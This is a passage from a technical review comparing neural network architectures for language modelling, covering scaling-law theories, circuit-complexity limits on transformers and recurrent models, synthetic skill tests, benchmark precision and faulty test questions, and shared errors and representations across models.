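Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within error over most of the range. This is the best quantitative test of any of these theories on real language, because they did not adjust the formula to match the loss curves. The test still depended partly on trained networks, which were needed to estimate u, but several types of model, including Mamba, gave consistent values of u on TinyStories.

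The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use any words within the distance its data allow. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, which should therefore have worse exponents. They suggest that many kinds of deep architecture, perhaps including convolutional networks and relatives of Mamba, have the same exponent but different coefficients. However, they measured the exponent only for transformers. The usable distance in their tests was also only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and process passages of 100,000 or more.

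*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of language. It argues from word frequencies to vocabulary growth, then to how uncertainty falls as context grows, and finally to the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the construction highly stylised and doubt how well it captures connections between distant words.

If the training text sets the exponent, developers could speed up progress by changing the text, even where switching between good architectures would not help. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a position paper, disputes this. It attributes an exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and proposes that changing the data or the architecture alters only the coefficients. The two predictions by Cagnetta and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement,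 because the gap between them is only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. Training the same transformer on texts with very different values of u and c would be a more decisive test.

### Architectures and optimisers that may change the exponent

Some results suggest that architecture can also affect the rate of improvement. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which the exponents for parameters, data and computation all changed when the architecture had the symmetry of the problem built in. For instance, rotating a molecule should rotate the forces in the same way. Language has no known symmetry that is equally exact. But on artificial data with a layered, grammar-like structure, convolutional networks can outperform the limit that Cagnetta and colleagues derive, because they apply the same operation at every position.

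The optimiser may also affect how quickly models improve with size. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simplified network with fixed random features, in which training adjusts only how the features combine. For data with statistics like those of language, ordinary gradient descent gave a scaling exponent of 0.12, while an optimiser that rescales each step to suit the shape of the problem gave 0.31. Making the model ten times larger reduces excess loss to about half its previous value at the higher exponent, and to about three quarters at the lower one.

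Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in large language models, and Ramani and Jain mention evidence that the advantage may fade with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, with simple gradient descent and found no clear difference in exponent. Hestness and colleagues had found the same in 2017. But Adam rescales its steps more crudely than the best method in the simplified network, so these comparisons don't rule out a larger effect.

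Other theories also allow the training method to affect the exponent. According to *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), the exponent rises if training reduces the redundancy among the features a network uses. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes raising it by removing some of the training data or changing the order of the examples.

### Explaining the LSTM

None of these theories predicted the lower exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the LSTM. To support their theory, Sharma and Kaplan cited the opposite finding by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that LSTMs and transformers scale alike over a wide range of sizes. Each theory can explain the new result in a different way, and each explanation leads to different experiments.

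On the manifold account, the LSTM must represent text in more dimensions than the transformer does. The LSTM's exponent for computation is 28 percent below the transformer's. If its exponent for parameters is also 28 percent lower, its number of dimensions, d, should be about 39 percent higher. Researchers could check this on networks they have already trained.

The skill account needs the extra assumption that rare skills take an LSTM more examples to learn than common ones. If τ grows with a skill's rank k as k^r, the data exponent becomes a/(1+a+r). An r of about 0.5 would lower that exponent by 28 percent, which means the hundredth skill would need ten times as many examples as the first. The puzzle dataset would be a good place to test this assumption, because the experimenter sets how often each skill appears.

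The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues suggests a more specific cause, which is that the LSTM's error signal reached back through only 32 tokens. Useful correlations extended about that far in their experiments. A network that cannot learn from more distant words would stop gaining from that part of any additional data. If this is the cause, the LSTM should do about as well as a transformer when both see only a short context, and worse as the context grows. Its loss should also level off as the data increase, instead of continuing to fall at a steady but lower rate. Letting the error signal reach further back should close much of the gap. If it didn't, the LSTM's small memory or single layer would be the more likely cause.

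## What each architecture cannot compute

Transformers train quickly on current chips because they process tokens in parallel, but this limits how many steps they can perform in sequence, with each step depending on the last. The number of layers sets that limit, however long the text is, whereas an LSTM can perform one such step for every token it reads.

This makes the hardware explanation precise. If chips favour shallow, highly parallel networks, and there are problems that none of these networks can solve, then the architectures share a limit. Such a limit differs from the "hardware lottery", which is the influence of chips on which designs researchers pursue at all.

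### The price of parallel computation

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with enough processors.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Their gates can count, for example by checking whether at least ten inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved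 it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass, assuming the transformer stores each number with limited precision, as real ones do. They attribute this limit on what transformers can compute to their parallel design, and speculate that there is a general tradeoff in which any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also mention that the restriction might help a network learn by narrowing what it can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

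The theorem rules out only exact solutions that work for inputs of any length, so a transformer may still solve short cases or get most answers right. It also doesn't cover a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

### Following a series of swaps

Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then those of cups 3 and 5. Ball A moves to cup 3 and then to cup 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, ball A ends up in cup 3. Someone who watches the swaps one by one only has to remember the current arrangement, and even a simple recurrent network can do the same. Theorists call this kind of problem state tracking. It also arises when a program changes its variables or when characters in a story exchange objects.

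A computer can do part of the work in parallel by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 128 swaps and about 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the length of the series, but a transformer's depth is fixed. If a circuit of constant depth could follow swaps of five objects, such circuits could solve every problem in NC¹, contrary to what most theorists believe.

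Some state tracking is much easier. To find out whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, you only need to check whether the number of flips is odd or even. The order doesn't matter, and a TC⁰ circuit can count all the flips at once.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 are also limited to TC⁰, even though they carry a memory forward. Mamba's update scales each number in the memory separately, so it cannot swap two of them. In the paper's experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn a task that involves tracking swaps with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one. A linear recurrent network also learned it with one layer when its update could mix the numbers in its memory in a way that depended on the input.

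Gated DeltaNet can swap two values in its memory if it uses the negative-eigenvalue extension. Suppose the values are 3 and 7. The extension lets an update reverse the difference between them, which leaves 7 and 3. Without it, an update can remove the difference, which leaves 5 and 5, but can't reverse it.

This is a problem for the strongest version of the parallelism tradeoff. The hybrid in the Olmo study, whose recurrent layers have the extension, trained about as fast as the transformer but can in theory solve problems that the transformer cannot. Parallel training still limits what a model can compute, because Merrill and colleagues place these hybrids in a class only slightly larger than NC¹, but the transformer had not reached that limit.

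### Finding one entry in a long list

Models with a fixed-size memory have the opposite weakness. They fail when they must read a long enough list of bits before receiving the position of the bit to output. Any position could be requested, so the memory must end up in a different state for each of the 2^n possible lists of n bits, which requires at least n bits of memory. This argument does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

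Attention avoids the problem by storing the whole text. For 32,000 tokens, one full attention layer configured as in Olmo 3 stores 268 million numbers, about 485 times as many as a recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid 7B.

Merrill and colleagues combined the two problems in a task called state-based recall. The input contains a list of bits, five pointers to entries in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model must report the bit that the first pointer indicates after all the swaps. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up all five bits first and then swap those. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve the task with its layers in either order, but that neither component can solve it alone.

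They also proved that a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating logical formulas of any length, if it receives enough blank tokens after the input to give it more room to compute. Even with these tokens, a transformer remains in TC⁰.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Transformers and Mamba are limited to TC⁰ | Proved for numbers of limited precision |
| Transformers and Mamba cannot follow swaps of five objects at every length | The unproven conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ |
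| A memory of fixed size cannot recall entries from lists of every length | Proved for numbers of limited precision |
| A hybrid can solve state-based recall | Proved by constructing one |
| Every equally parallel architecture has limits like the transformer's | Speculation |

### Testing the theory on small models

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist, so Merrill and colleagues trained small four-layer models on short pieces of artificial code. In the state-tracking test, the code repeatedly changed five variables, and the model had to give the final value of one. The training examples for this test included statements that revealed some of the intermediate values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 256 new examples, from the best of several training runs for each design.

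| Test | Guessing | Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 8 updates | 20 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 20 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Recall from 128 bits | 50 | 96 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| State-based recall, 32 bits and 32 swaps | 50 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| State-based recall, 128 bits and 128 swaps | 50 | 54 | 64 | 100 | 57 |

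The weaknesses match the theory, and only the full hybrid solved the combined task at every length. Removing negative eigenvalues left the hybrid's recall intact but ruined its performance on the longest tasks that involved swaps.

However, the models failed at much shorter lengths than the theorems require. The transformer was right only 51 percent of the time after four updates, although a constant-depth circuit can easily handle four. This may be partly because training moved on to programs with 64 updates. The pure Gated DeltaNet could hold thousands of numbers in each layer's memory, more than enough to store 128 bits. The theory correctly predicted which design would struggle with which task, but these failures probably reflect what the models could learn in the time available.

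### What changed when every design got the same small part

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a wider range of skills with artificial data. He wanted to avoid the noise in small experiments on real text, where a different random starting point can change a benchmark score by several points. Each of his five tasks isolates one skill, and the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps:

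- **Depth:** follow a chain of links between items in a shuffled list, such as finding the item eight links away.
- **Breadth:** list everything on which a given item depends, directly or indirectly.
- **Knowledge capacity:** memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures to each one.
- **Knowledge manipulation:** calculate with numbers from 0 to 22, using arithmetic tables learned in training.
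- **Structure:** produce long sequences that obey a grammar with nested rules.

For most tasks, Allen-Zhu trained models of four sizes at three levels of difficulty, giving every architecture the same data and number of training steps. In the first comparison, gated linear attention (GLA), a simple linear recurrent network, did worst. Mamba 2 did well on the two knowledge tasks but poorly on reasoning. Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer on breadth, while the transformer was best on depth and structure.

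That ranking was partly unfair, because Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet both contain a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, while the transformer and GLA do not. This matters when, for example, a text contains "A B" and later "A", and the model has to predict "B". When the model reads the first A, it cannot yet see the B that follows. A transformer typically uses one attention layer to attach information about A to the neighbouring B, and another to find that B when A appears again.

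Allen-Zhu's Canon layer passes information between neighbours more cheaply. It adds a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector for token t, and each component of the vector has its own learned weights w. Adding these layers throughout a small transformer increases its parameter count by less than 0.5 percent. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a basic implementation slowed training and text generation by roughly 12 to 21 percent.

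With Canon layers, the transformer could follow chains two to four times as long. GLA went from following one link to following four, and matched or surpassed Mamba 2. Gated DeltaNet gained the least. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba 2's built-in convolution, its performance fell to about that of the original GLA. Much of the apparent difference between linear recurrent designs had come from a minor component that only some of them had.

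Several larger differences survived after every architecture had Canon layers.

| Skill | Result with Canon layers in every architecture |
|---|---|
| Depth | Transformers followed chains two to four times as long as the linear recurrent networks did |
| Breadth | Gated DeltaNet was level with the transformers or slightly ahead, and Mamba 2 was last |
| Knowledge capacity | Linear recurrent networks stored about 40 percent more |
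| Knowledge manipulation | About equal, except that GLA was behind |
| Structure | A transformer with reduced position encoding was ahead of the rest |

Recurrent networks are better at following swaps, but they did worse on depth because each link in Allen-Zhu's task requires another look-up in a list, which tests recall repeatedly. He found that the linear recurrent networks struggled to reach 99 percent accuracy even on one or two links. Such errors accumulate as the chain grows. If each look-up succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of eight succeeds 66 percent of the time and a chain of sixteen 44 percent.

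The networks had enough memory to store the list. One version of it needed fewer than 1,700 bits, while Mamba 2 carried about 1.2 million numbers from token to token. Allen-Zhu concludes that the networks make errors when they compress the list and when they retrieve entries from it. He also warns that failures in his tests show how quickly an architecture learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it.

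### Why average scores barely show these gaps

Suppose 2 percent of the questions in a benchmark require a model to track many changes. If one architecture answers all of them correctly, another answers half, and the two do equally well on the rest, their average scores differ by one point. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, changing only the random seed moved scores by 3 or 4 points on some standard tests and by 9 points on one test of retrieving facts from documents. Most of the differences between architectures could not be distinguished from this noise.

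A test can also be too hard to reveal a difference between architectures. Allen-Zhu gave the same models three people's birth years and statements such as "this person was born in the same year as that one", then asked for a birth year they could work out only by combining two facts. Every architecture scored between 30 and 36 percent, about the same as guessing among three years.

The weakness in recall did show up on real text. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, transformers beat the linear recurrent networks at retrieving facts, even from passages of 500 tokens or fewer. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waleffe and colleagues found that pure Mamba models with 8 billion parameters matched or beat transformers on standard language tasks but fell well behind on recall.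 A hybrid with attention in 7 to 8 percent of its layers closed the gap.

Released models show an even larger contrast. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B with Falcon Mamba, a pure Mamba model with about as many parameters and training tokens. Falcon Mamba scored 64.2 on multiple-choice science questions, close to Olmo 3's 66.2. On RULER, which tests the use of information from long texts, it scored 49.0 at 8,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 scored 91.2. Differences in training text could explain some of this gap, but the similar science scores make it unlikely that Falcon Mamba is a weaker model overall.

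There is much less evidence that better state tracking helps at scale. In the scaling runs, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues did about as well on benchmark questions as the hybrid without them. After the second stage of training, Olmo Hybrid 7B scored 17.7 on the programming test LBPP and the transformer scored 17.8. These tests may rarely require a model to follow many updates, which it would need to do to trace a long program but not necessarily to write a short one.

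Allen-Zhu reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agree with his artificial tests. For instance, Canon layers still clearly improved transformers. This agreement is encouraging for the method, but independent replication would be more convincing.

Given these results, limits on what the architectures can compute probably do not explain why their average losses are so similar. Transformers and Gated DeltaNets fail at different tasks, so it would be a coincidence if those failures limited both to the same level. Hybrids can overcome both weaknesses, which also favours the many-routes reading, because developers did not have to abandon parallel training to fix a fault in one design.

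### Approximate workarounds

A trained model may not need an exact method, because it could learn shortcuts for common cases or memorise the results of short series of updates. Merrill and colleagues assume this in their theory of scaling, but they did not look for such workarounds in trained language models.

Among their small models, the hybrid without negative eigenvalues still answered 96 percent of state-tracking questions correctly after 64 updates, the length of the longest programs it was trained on. At 128 updates, its accuracy fell to 36 percent, while the full hybrid stayed at 100. This is some indirect evidence that the weaker hybrid had learned a method that worked only up to about its training lengths.

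An architecture that lacks a step needed for a task can sometimes still do the task with a much larger network. In a test of copying 500 tokens, Allen-Zhu found that a transformer with one layer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while one with two layers succeeded with 16. Adding a Canon layer to the one-layer model also reduced the requirement to 16.

But models don't always learn a workaround. The small transformer failed to track even eight updates, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that transformers and Mamba-type networks also struggled with some easier tracking problems that no theorem rules out for them. A benchmark of short programs might not reveal a workaround, because a model using one would fail only on programs longer than those it was trained on.

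## Whether models with equal scores behave alike

Two models with equal scores don't necessarily solve a test in the same way. Their true accuracy may also differ, because benchmark scores are less precise than they look.

### How precise a score is

Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question on a 500-question benchmark correctly. The standard error of its score, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two such models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so their scores must differ by about 5 points before a researcher can be 95 percent confident that one model is better.

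A paired test, in which both models answer the same questions, is more precise. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores, and there are fewer of those when the models make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect for two models that each score about 80 percent on the same 500 questions.

| Questions both models get wrong | Questions only one model gets right | Difference needed |
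|---|---|---|
| 4%, as expected if errors are unrelated | 160 | 5.0 points |
| 12% | 80 | 3.5 points |
| 18% | 20 | 1.8 points |

These margins account only for the choice of questions. Training with a different random seed adds more noise, as it did in Allen-Zhu's experiments. An architecture that needs much less training text than its rival could therefore easily tie with it on a benchmark of this size.

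### Ceilings and faulty questions

Adding questions reduces chance error but doesn't fix faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, with automated tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

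That share is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model could solve every problem correctly and still score as low as 84 percent. If several architectures levelled off near that score, they would appear to share a limit, but the cause would be the tests. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise scores for reasons unrelated to programming ability.

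FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The update included a corrected version of the hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems instead of 50. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on this tier was about 5 percent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on the corrected version in September 2026.

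In little more than a year, the tier went from too hard to rank most models to too easy to rank the best ones. Even in between, it could detect only large differences. If two models were tested on separate sets of 43 problems and each solved about half, their scores would have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be detectable.

Scores can also be distorted when one model grades another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, rated 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher ratings to models that resembled them, even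 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

These problems support the idea that tests are too insensitive to tell architectures apart. But they can't explain why architectures reach similar losses in matched training runs, because loss is measured on ordinary text, without an answer key or a grader.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Even with a perfect test, two models could reach the same score by answering different questions correctly. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes overlap, beyond what chance would produce:

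κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each scores 80 percent and both are wrong on 12 percent of the questions. Each is then wrong alone on another 8 percent, so both are right on 72 percent, and the observed agreement is 84 percent. Two models with unrelated errors would both be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent by chance. κ is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean the models failed on exactly the same questions.

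Goel and colleagues point out that this measure ignores which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. Their alternative, CAPA, counts agreement only when the models give the same answer, and weights each answer by the probability the model assigns to it.

In the example above, if every question has ten options and we ignore confidence, CAPA is 0.55 when the two models always choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both miss, and 0.21 when they never do. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

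### A shared order of learning

Some of the best evidence that different networks behave alike comes from the order in which they learn to classify images. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of a ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet on ImageNet. All three are convolutional networks, but their final error rates ranged from 24 to 45 percent. For each image, the researchers calculated the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so an image that most copies learned early had a high score.

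The scores from two separate groups of ResNets had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet and the much weaker AlexNet. The ResNets first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned harder ones. Networks trained on different random portions of a dataset also learned the test images in nearly the same order.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether this order simply reflects which images are easy for any learning method. They trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, on CIFAR-10. The correlation between its learning order and that of a convolutional network was only 0.35. When AdaBoost used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose sharply, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

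The shared order also disappeared when the data lacked natural structure. Networks memorised randomly assigned labels in different orders, and the same was true when they learned to classify some kinds of artificial data. Similar behaviour therefore depends on both the data and the type of learner.

These results favour the explanation that many designs suffice, because networks of very different quality learn the same things first. They also fit Michaud and colleagues' theory that networks learn common skills before rare ones, although Hacohen and colleagues didn't measure how common each visual pattern was. The comparison between architectures included no transformers, so it can't show whether attention changes the order of learning.

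### Why language models make the same mistakes

Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. On the Helm leaderboard, where questions had four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

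The researchers then estimated the increase in this agreement associated with each characteristic of a pair, holding the others constant. The table gives these increases in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face, 349 models | Helm, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture label | 7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

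The architecture result is less relevant here because its labels are names of software classes, such as Llama, Qwen2 and Mistral, and these three are all transformers. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are also modified versions of the same few originals, so the 7.6 points may mostly reflect shared starting weights. The result is weak evidence about the difference between attention and recurrence.

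The company label is also imperfect, because models sold by different companies may have more of their training in common than outsiders can see. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues tested the effect of architecture more directly. They compared a Mamba model and a transformer, both from one developer's Falcon3 family, with two outside transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The outside models' accuracies were within 5 percent of the Mamba model's. The table gives the CAPA similarity of each pair before and after tuning to follow instructions.

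| Pair | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. Before tuning, the two Falcon models were more alike than any pair from different developers. After tuning, the Falcon transformer was about four times as similar to Llama as before, perhaps because developers tune their models on similar instructions.

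But the table also suggests that architecture affects which mistakes a model makes. In all four comparisons with an outside model, the Falcon Mamba was less than half as similar to that model as the Falcon transformer was. This is only one pair of models, though, and their training may have differed in other ways.

Accuracy has a more consistent effect. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and the trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions.

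One possible explanation is that good models learn the same things from similar data, including the same misconceptions. Another is that questions with faulty answer keys make up a larger share of those they still miss. Two models that both gave the correct answer would then appear to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend, but they didn't correct the answer keys.

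The questions that every model misses would be a good place to look for such errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was usually much higher, and on some questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Either a common misconception or an error in the answer key could produce this pattern.

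Forecasting questions avoid the problem of wrong answer keys, because events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result. But any two sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something surprising happens, so surprising events account for part of the correlation.

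Shared mistakes could also slow progress that depends on training models on one another's outputs. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average, and it rose more on tasks where the two models' original mistakes differed more. This relationship weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for the gap in accuracy between the models. If the best models come to make the same mistakes, this kind of training will help them less, however many companies build them.

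### How training loss carries over to tests

The leaderboard studies can't cleanly separate the effects of data and architecture, because released models differ in both. Testing Chollet's claim about data requires varying the two separately, as *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) did. It examined how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on benchmark questions.

They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Some came from their own training runs, mainly of a Llama-style transformer and a Mamba model with about 420 million parameters each. Others were public GPT, Llama and Mamba models. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As a model trains, both losses fall, and its checkpoints trace a curve:

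L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^s + E_test

E_text and E_test are the estimated irreducible losses on the text and the test, and K and s set the shape of the curve. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset moved it slightly. Changing the tokeniser usually had a minor effect. Replacing Llama with Mamba hardly moved the curve, and model size, the length of the training passages, the learning rate and its schedule had almost no effect.

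The next table compares pairs of models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text (here without copyrighted material), C4 is a large collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on new text of the same kind | Loss on MMLU | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
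| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Within each pair, the losses on text match to two decimal places and the average test losses are close. Switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu cut the loss on MMLU by more than half for both architectures. The Pile models had the lowest loss on text like their training data but did much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models, so a low training loss is useful only if the text resembles what the tests require.

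Architecture did have some effect. Among models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average test loss was 0.16 lower than Llama's, mostly because of two sets of science questions and MMLU. A slightly smaller pair of models had nearly the same gap, 0.18, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the gap is only about a quarter of the smallest improvement either architecture gained from training on FineWeb-Edu instead of another dataset.

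These findings describe how loss relates to performance on tests, not how much computation it takes to reach a given loss. An architecture that trains twice as efficiently would reach each point on the same curve with half the computation. The findings are therefore compatible with the savings from hybrids and with the LSTM's growing disadvantage in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its efficiency without harming its performance on tests.

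That advice doesn't apply to every kind of task. The benchmarks used short questions about common sense, science and general knowledge. None required a model to find a detail in a long document or follow many updates, and synthetic tests of those abilities show clear differences between the architectures. The models trained for the study were also small. On one set of science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, although its loss on the correct answers still fell predictably.

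For ordinary knowledge questions, though, this is the clearest evidence that data determines what models learn. It supports Chollet's view, but it doesn't show that the data limited how far the models could improve, because their losses were still falling. It also can't separate the effect of data from that of the training task, since every model learned by predicting the next token. One result suggests that the training method can matter too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that adding layers gradually during training changed how well a model's loss carried over to other tasks.

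### Similarity inside the networks

If two architectures learn the same things from the same text, they might also represent them in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge, even between image models and text models. If so, an architecture would mostly affect how quickly a network reaches a common solution. But testing this requires a reliable way to compare the representations of two networks.

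Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. Researchers train a small connecting layer to translate between them and keep all other weights fixed. If the combined network still works well, the later layers can use what the early layers produce. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that joining networks trained from different random starting weights raised the error rate by at most 3 percentage points. Joining a network trained with labels and one trained without them raised it by at most 5 points. The error was much higher when, as a check, they used untrained early layers.

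These experiments mostly joined networks of the same architecture, so they don't establish that a transformer and a convolutional network have compatible representations. They do show how much the apparent similarity of two networks can depend on the measure. A common similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was sometimes near zero for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Bansal and colleagues explain that such scores count every feature equally, including features that don't affect the network's answers.

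Similarity scores can also be high for networks that work differently. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether the scores neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains could identify a known architecture. The study used six image networks, including convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a Mixer. When the researchers predicted one network's activity from another's, the best match for some layers was the wrong architecture. Parts of an ordinary ResNet, for instance, matched a recurrent network better than they matched another ResNet. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for the networks tested, but some incorrect ones scored almost as high.

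*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, cautions that networks can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms. It compares convolutional networks and vision transformers to the wings of birds and insects, which evolved separately but serve the same purpose. The article cites evidence that the two kinds of network differ in their early layers and become more alike in later ones.

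If representations do converge, this would support the explanation that many designs suffice, because different networks would have learned much the same solution. But two networks could also develop similar representations because their data or training task limits them in the same way. A more useful experiment would be to stitch together a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet trained on the same text, then repeat the test with models trained on different texts. If changing the text reduced performance more than changing the architecture did, the pattern that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in test losses would extend to internal representations.

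## Which architectures developers adopt, and why

Most matched comparisons of language models stop at about 7 billion parameters. Companies train models up to 400 times larger, and their choices show which designs they trust with a full training budget. But a company picks its architecture, data, model size and training methods together, so nobody can tell from a released model's score how much the architecture contributed. These choices are more useful for showing which designs work at all at the largest scales, and what a design needs besides a low loss.

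### What the leading open models use

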